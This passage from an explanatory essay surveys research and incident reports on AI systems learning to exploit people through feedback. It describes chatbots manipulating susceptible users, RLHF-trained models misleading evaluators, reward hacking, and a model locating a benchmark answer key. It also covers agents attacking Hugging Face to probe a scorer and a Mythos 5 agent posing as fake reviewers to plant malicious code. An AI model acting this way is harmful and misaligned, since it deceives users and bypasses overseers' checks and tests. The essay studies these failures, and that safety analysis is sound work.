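These behaviors appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward the model for encouraging their bad habits. Each user came with a character note, and the notes for this 2% suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged their bad habits and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have displeased 98% of users, so the model could get the highest score only by treating the two groups differently.

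A language model might already have learned from its training text that gullible people are easier to influence. To check whether the effect depended on that, Williams and colleagues removed the remarks about gullibility and instead made the susceptible users like red and the others like blue, with equal numbers of each. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than before. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more cautious. They had made up the link between liking red and rewarding encouragement to gamble, so the model couldn't have learned it from its training text. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a model can use feedback to learn regularities about people that its training text doesn't contain.

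In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so only later messages could reveal which group a user belonged to. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users. The researchers expect these rates to depend on how common susceptible users are, because encouraging an unfamiliar user means guessing which group the user belongs to.

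### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was. Those tests often failed to detect the harmful behavior anyway. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

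The researchers also had a second language model screen out harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, screening stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings but led it to talk users out of booking instead. The screening model often missed this, even though the researchers had told it that hiding errors from the user counted as deception. In effect, training selected for behavior that the screening model let through.

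All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues say that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) gives a more specific reason to distrust simulated ratings. It compares 1.17 million answers from three online platforms with what language models write when asked for more engaging answers. The models added evidence and step-by-step reasoning. On the platforms, engagement was associated mainly with emotional and expressive writing, and was slightly lower for answers with more explicit reasoning. A simulated user may therefore reward things that real people don't.

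The simulations still show how the loop finds and exploits any regularity, but not how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, which seems reasonable for a product with millions of users.

### Hearts from real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta trained a chatbot on reactions from real people, using the heart emojis that Meta AI users attach to about one in a thousand messages. The researchers trained a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people will rate an output, on a million examples of messages with and without hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users.

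They then trained a Llama model to score well on predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. In live tests with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight increased.

When training gave too much weight to users' heart reactions, the model began to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so a goodbye attracts hearts without improving the answer. This manipulation is very mild, but the model learned it from real users' behavior.

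Han's reward model is clearly a model of people, but it isn't part of the chatbot. The developers put knowledge about a population into the reward model, and training transfers some of it to the chatbot as habits.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Developers more often use feedback from paid evaluators, in a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They usually train a reward model to imitate the evaluators, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at its task or only better at seeming right.

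The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of such arguments, and another from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. In the second task, the model wrote a program and earned a reward if it passed the two easiest available tests, because the researchers had noticed that evaluators usually try a few simple cases.

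New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
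| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three, and the evaluators did not put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions, and after training they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests.

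Before training, the model sometimes contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when arguing for wrong answers. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and people found its invented statistics and quotations more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. One passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

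### The dispute over Wen's results

Wen and colleagues present these effects as an unintended result of normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that the training was far from normal. (Carroll also co-led the study of simulated users, so the critics are hardly skeptical of the general danger.)

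In the question task, the code cut off each story after about 480 tokens, although the passages averaged around 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models never saw the story. Since the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognize it, training could reward little except a plausible argument. When the critics repeated the original training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

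They then reran the general-preferences setting, one of the three, with the full stories restored and a newer model that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They had little computing time and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They found milder faults in the programming task, where the code had truncated roughly a third of the problems, but doubted that these explained most of the effect there.

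Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that shortened inputs are common outside the richest labs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text.

The critics seem right that the study doesn't establish how often competent RLHF misleads people. They accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in deployed products, and the best-known example is the 2025 update to GPT-4o. The study's human results are still evidence for a narrower claim, that when a system can't learn the right answer and its judge can't check it, training can produce arguments that fool people who weren't involved in the training. Reviewers of a superhuman theorem prover might often be in the judge's position.

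### Recommenders that change what people want

Every model described so far in this section had been trained on a great deal of text about people before the feedback began. A recommender system, which chooses what to show each user of a website, can start without any such training. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied whether training could lead such a system to change its users' preferences. All of their results come from simulated users.

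At each step *t*, the simulated user has preferences *u*ₜ and picks an item *x*ₜ from a menu. Her engagement is the product *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ, which is high when the item suits her. A recommender trained for the long term maximizes

Σₜ *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ

The recommender can raise total engagement by finding items that match a user's preferences, or by shifting her preferences toward ones that are easier to match. The simulated users drifted toward tastes they expected the menus to satisfy, and users with particular tastes made more predictable choices, which allowed higher engagement.

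Over ten steps, the long-term recommender averaged 7.49 in engagement, compared with 5.71 for one trained to maximize engagement only on the next choice. It did so by pushing users toward one range of tastes. Its recommendations scored −0.08 when judged by users' original preferences, compared with 1.99 for the short-term recommender. When the researchers added a penalty for shifting preferences, the long-term recommender's engagement fell to 5.28 and its score by the original preferences rose to 6.21.

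Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on a user model learned from 7,500 recorded histories of menus and choices. The recommender trained without the penalty again drew simulated users away from their original tastes. The learned model ranked the penalized and unpenalized recommenders correctly, but it gave the unpenalized one a combined score of 7.17 when its true score was 3.36, so a developer who relied on the model would have underestimated the harm.

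The researchers chose conditions in which shifting users' preferences would be rewarded, and they don't claim that real users change in the same way. Under those conditions, the recommender learned to change its users' preferences using only six kinds of menu and a score, without any text about the users or any concept of persuasion.

### Proof checkers and human judges

A correct proof checker's verdict depends only on the proof. If *c* is any fact about the makers' psychology, then

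P(accept | proof, *c*) = P(accept | proof)

so even a billion verdicts would teach the theorem prover nothing about *c*. With a human judge, the two sides can differ, and each yes-or-no verdict can carry up to one bit. A hundred thousand verdicts from reviewers have room for as much information as the records that taught Dezfouli's system to bias people's choices, although most of it would concern whether the proofs were correct. These experiments support the direction of Shah's guess about process feedback.

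For a direct comparison, Wen and colleagues retrained their models with rewards for true correctness, meaning the right answer to a question or a program that passed all its tests. Correctness rose, and people accepted wrong outputs far less often than after the original training. On questions, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing because the training hadn't rewarded it for convincing anyone, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

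But an automatic score can still carry information about people. A program also computed the reward in Wen's original programming task, and the researchers had designed it to imitate human evaluators. Its verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. The full set of tests correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49. By training on the program's rewards, the model learned how to get its work past people. Developers of a STEM AI could make the same mistake by scoring its designs with an automated version of the checks that engineers usually perform.

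Developers also become part of the training loop when they repair it. Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* describes training a coding assistant on live interactions with users. At first, training discarded any example in which the assistant made an invalid request to one of its tools, so the assistant learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. This exploited a rule in the software and involved no knowledge of people. The developers noticed, changed the scoring, and dealt with other tricks as they appeared. Repeated repairs like these create the weaker selection pressure that Kumar and Garrabrant described, which favors faults that developers don't notice.

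What the theorem prover could learn from human reviewers would also depend on what it tries. Williams's chatbot could already produce flattery and excuses, so feedback only had to make them more common. A prover that writes only formal proofs is unlikely to hit on flattery, just as the copies of LLaMA without documents about Pangolin were unlikely to hit on German. But it can vary the length of a proof, the order of its steps and the way it divides them into lemmas. It could therefore learn from reviewers' rewards where people stop reading carefully, but probably not how to frighten or charm them.

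### Whether the habits transfer

One could still object that such habits are too narrow to do strategic harm. A goodbye that attracts heart reactions is useless for anything else. To serve a larger scheme, a habit would have to work on new people, in new situations and for new aims.

The evidence that habits work on new people is fairly strong. Wen's evaluators had no part in the training, and Han's reward model predicted the reactions of later users. Williams and colleagues never gave their chatbot the same opening situation twice, though one or two models played all of its users. A habit should transfer when it exploits something that many people share, but targeting an individual also requires information about that person. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will judge a given output, so this feedback can teach it only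 what works on evaluators in general. A system can reach level 4 with anonymous judges but needs identifiable ones to reach level 5.

Habits sometimes carry over to new situations. Williams's chatbots easily generalized to topics held back from training, and the one trained to give advice also lied consistently about bookings, which it had never practiced. El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on narrow sets of unsafe examples began to behave harmfully in unrelated areas. All of these were language models, which had learned from human text how one kind of bad behavior relates to another. A theorem prover might have learned no connection between burying errors and other ways of misleading people.

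The objection is strongest when a system is given a new aim. A system rewarded for approval learns which actions win approval, but little about which actions would make someone angry, generous or careless with a password. Dezfouli and colleagues could train both a selfish trustee and a fair one because they had a model of investors they could use for either aim. If the prover had learned only a habit of hiding errors, it would need new feedback for a new aim.

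A language model may be able to turn a habit into explicit knowledge it can use. When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it sometimes described manipulating susceptible users for their own good. It also seemed able to give the correct reason for treating these users differently, though nobody had taught it to explain this. The researchers warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers, and they used an extreme prompt to get it. Other researchers have trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it does so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reproduced that model as a test for auditors in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

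Approval is also useful for many aims. If reviewers decide which proofs or designs their organization relies on, a system that can get flawed work past them already has the ability it needs for any plan that depends on their acceptance. The prover would still have to acquire such a plan, and its habit of getting flawed work past reviewers wouldn't help it predict how they would respond once they found the errors.

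## Reports on deployed systems and agents with live access

Developers and evaluators have published accounts of systems that dealt with real users or acted on the open internet. They usually publish because something unusual happened, so the accounts can show that a behavior is possible but not how common it is. Unlike the theorem prover, all these systems had learned from vast amounts of human text. The accounts still show what such systems tried to find out about the people and programs that judged them.

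### A flattering update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. One of the changes was an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much the ratings contributed.

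If OpenAI is right, this was the feedback loop from Williams's simulations, occurring in a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used each week. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model inferred anything about its users or its makers. Trial and error during training gave it a habit that earned good ratings on average.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, though none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

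This resembles the problem with audits that Kumar and Garrabrant described. OpenAI's user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the training had rewarded the model for similar ratings. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well in the trial whether or not its answers were good. The expert testers were probably a more independent check, because they judged the model against OpenAI's standards for how it should behave.

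OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Suspecting a test and finding out which one

A system that reasons about its situation may conclude that it is being tested. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a case in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026). BrowseComp is a *benchmark*, a standard set of test problems, that measures how well a model can find obscure information on the web.

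According to the newsletter Natural 20, Opus 4.6 made hundreds of failed attempts at one question, searching in several languages, before analyzing the question itself. It concluded that the question looked artificial and might come from a benchmark, and added phrases such as "puzzle question" and "LLM evaluation" to its searches. It ruled out GAIA, another benchmark, after checking the question against 122 of GAIA's 165 public validation questions. It then worked through other benchmarks it could name, including BrowseComp. The Decoder reports that it also sent out sub-agents, helper programs with narrower instructions, to search for material about BrowseComp. It eventually found the answer key and used it.

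The model inferred only that it might be in a test. It relied on the wording of the question, a long run of failures, and what it had read about benchmarks, whose questions resembled this one. It remembered the names of likely benchmarks from its training but had to look up the rest. Without web access, it could have guessed that the test was BrowseComp, but it could hardly have confirmed the guess or obtained the answers.

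The search through GAIA shows how much evidence a lookup can add. A match would have settled whether the question came from GAIA, but the model found none in the first 122 of the 165 questions. If the question had been in GAIA, and was equally likely to be any of the 165, there was a 43 in 165 chance, or about 26%, that it was among those the model hadn't checked. Finding no match was therefore evidence of a little under 4 to 1 against the question being from GAIA.

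Looking things up has features of both passive evidence and interactive probing. The model chose what to read, so it could look for whatever would distinguish one benchmark from another, much as Angluin's learner chooses its questions. But it wasn't acting on anyone, and its searches didn't change the pages it read. It learned about a test and its answers, but not how Anthropic's staff would respond to a model that used an answer key.

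In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that an improved screening process flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways when it worked with several agents at once. The company blocked the leaked material and reran those problems. The model solved eight of them without it, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

The full set contained 1,266 problems. According to a summary of *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, most of the leaks came from ordinary sources such as papers and blog posts that contained answers. The model suspected a test and then identified it in only two runs. That is about 0.16% of the problems, but it doesn't estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognizes an evaluation. The screening looked for leaked answers, so it would have missed runs in which the model suspected a test but carried on with the question, or never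 wrote its suspicion down.

A proper measurement would also need examples of ordinary use, because a model that described every conversation as a test would recognize all the evaluations without distinguishing them from ordinary use. It would then compare how often the model describes conversations as tests when they are and when they aren't.

"This is a test" belongs at level 2 of the five levels, because it means the problem has a source with a purpose. Identifying the test as BrowseComp is far more specific, but it is still about the problem and not the people who set it. The theorem prover might likewise suspect that a particularly awkward theorem was a trap, but it couldn't look the theorem up.

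### A mistaken belief about a scorer

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, when they were supposed to be completing a test of hacking skill. A program called the scorer decided whether an agent had passed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and much less by a wish to steal answers.

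Mistakes in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and these agents were looking for a way to pass anyway. They had already worked out the answers the scorer expected, but they had concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added this check, so the answers alone would have been enough.

The agents were right that a program would score them, and the paper explained in detail how it might work. But their prediction was wrong because the paper described the test's design, not the version OpenAI was running. Companies that read the same paper could differ on whether to add the check, and an agent with only the paper couldn't tell which kind of company it was dealing with.

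The agents also seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't look at their written reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that they may have learned this during training, because OpenAI tries not to train on such reasoning, or got it from the paper or other background knowledge. If they learned it during training, they picked up one of their makers' habits from the pattern of rewards alone, just as the theorem prover might learn where reviewers stop reading.

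However, the agents wanted to understand a program. In the cases METR saw, whenever agents explained why they wanted to tamper with the records of their work, their aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The attack was a serious failure, but an accurate description of the scorer would have been little help in manipulating anyone.

METR's conclusion about motive has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI with more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says the report notes any other removal important to the conclusions.

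### Fake reviewers on a software project

A third case, from the same month, did involve deceiving people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave agents a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. It let them use the internet and turned off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous behavior. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Anyone can read the code of such a project and propose changes, and a *maintainer* decides which to accept.

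*Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the agent chose its target by mistake. The maintainer's email address used a domain name that the agent had already seen in its test environment, and the agent took this as a sign that the project was connected to its task. It looked up the project's maintainers, created false identities, and submitted the malicious code disguised as a bug fix.

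Reuters (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a public warning. The agent replied that the change was harmless, then used a second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, to agree with itself and press the maintainer to accept the change. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), a blog post about AISI's technical paper, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting from the second account so that the comment would look like independent feedback. The first account then thanked the second for the "independent verification".

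The agent first denied that the change contained anything malicious. It later replaced the code with a new version and said publicly that it had fixed an accidental mistake. AISI says the agent considered adopting yet another identity to continue.

Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess" whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help assess it, and both checks confirmed his suspicion. The maintainer then rejected the change for security reasons. In its summary, AISI credits human review with stopping the code, but the first person to raise the alarm was from outside the project. He assumed he was arguing with a human hacker, because the other side was so clearly lying to him.

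### Whether the agent thought the people were real

If the agent concluded that it was in a test, it was right, but it was mistaken about where the test ended. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes a passage in which the agent judged it more likely that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was "genuinely real", but the agent apparently still treated the developers as part of the exercise. AISI calls the evidence mixed and says it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world.

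The answer matters a great deal for judging whether the agent was willing to deceive real people, but less for judging what it knew about people, because it would have needed the same knowledge to deceive a convincing fictional maintainer.

The agent's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of why it acted. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that AISI's investigators worked partly from a smaller model's summaries of that reasoning. At one point, the smaller model appeared to refuse to continue and wrote that it wouldn't assist with such plans. The article adds that Anthropic's own research has often found written reasoning to be inaccurate, while later work by METR suggests that it can still be very informative. In this case, the agent's actions support the summary, since it posted from a second account after its first reply and presented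 that account as independent.

### What generic knowledge of people achieved

The agent knew that people generally give more weight to a second opinion if it seems independent, and that they are more suspicious when two comments look coordinated. A language model can learn such general facts about people from its training text.

The fake reviewer made Demir begin to doubt himself, but he could check the code without relying on anyone's opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he starts with even odds that the change is malicious, and that an honest reviewer is three times as likely to approve a clean change as a malicious one. Two approvals he believes are independent move the odds to 9 to 1 that the change is clean. He then runs the code and sees behavior that is 95 times as likely from malicious code as from clean code. Even if he still trusts both reviewers, the odds are now 95 to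 9, or more than 10 to 1, that the change is malicious.

In the persuasion trials, people had to judge political claims within a short conversation, so they had less opportunity to do this.

The agent had also researched the wrong people. It looked up the maintainers, but Demir, a student who happened to be reading the project's page, stopped it. Even a perfect model of the maintainer would not have helped it predict what Demir would do. To predict how an open institution will respond, an agent needs some idea of who else might step in, which is often harder to find out than how a known person thinks.

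None of this shows that generic knowledge is too weak for manipulation. Reuters couldn't reach the maintainer, and it isn't clear what would have happened if Demir had spent that week on something else. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. The agent also adjusted its approach after each setback, and one failed attempt doesn't show how it would have done over many projects.

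The frequency is equally uncertain. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs, and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 were part of one agent's sustained effort, so there were far fewer than 19 independent examples. Some runs also had faulty instructions that led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the challenge by the intended route. The agents in the Hugging Face attack and Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp had also been failing at their tasks. Repeated failure may lead a system to investigate whoever or whatever is judging it, although AISI found similar behavior in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

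AISI discovered the agent's activity from unusual network traffic, not because anyone monitoring the test noticed the deception. Anthropic planned to assess the transcripts itself, and AISI planned to arrange an independent review by METR. According to iTnews, AISI has also scanned around 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for similar behavior it might have missed.
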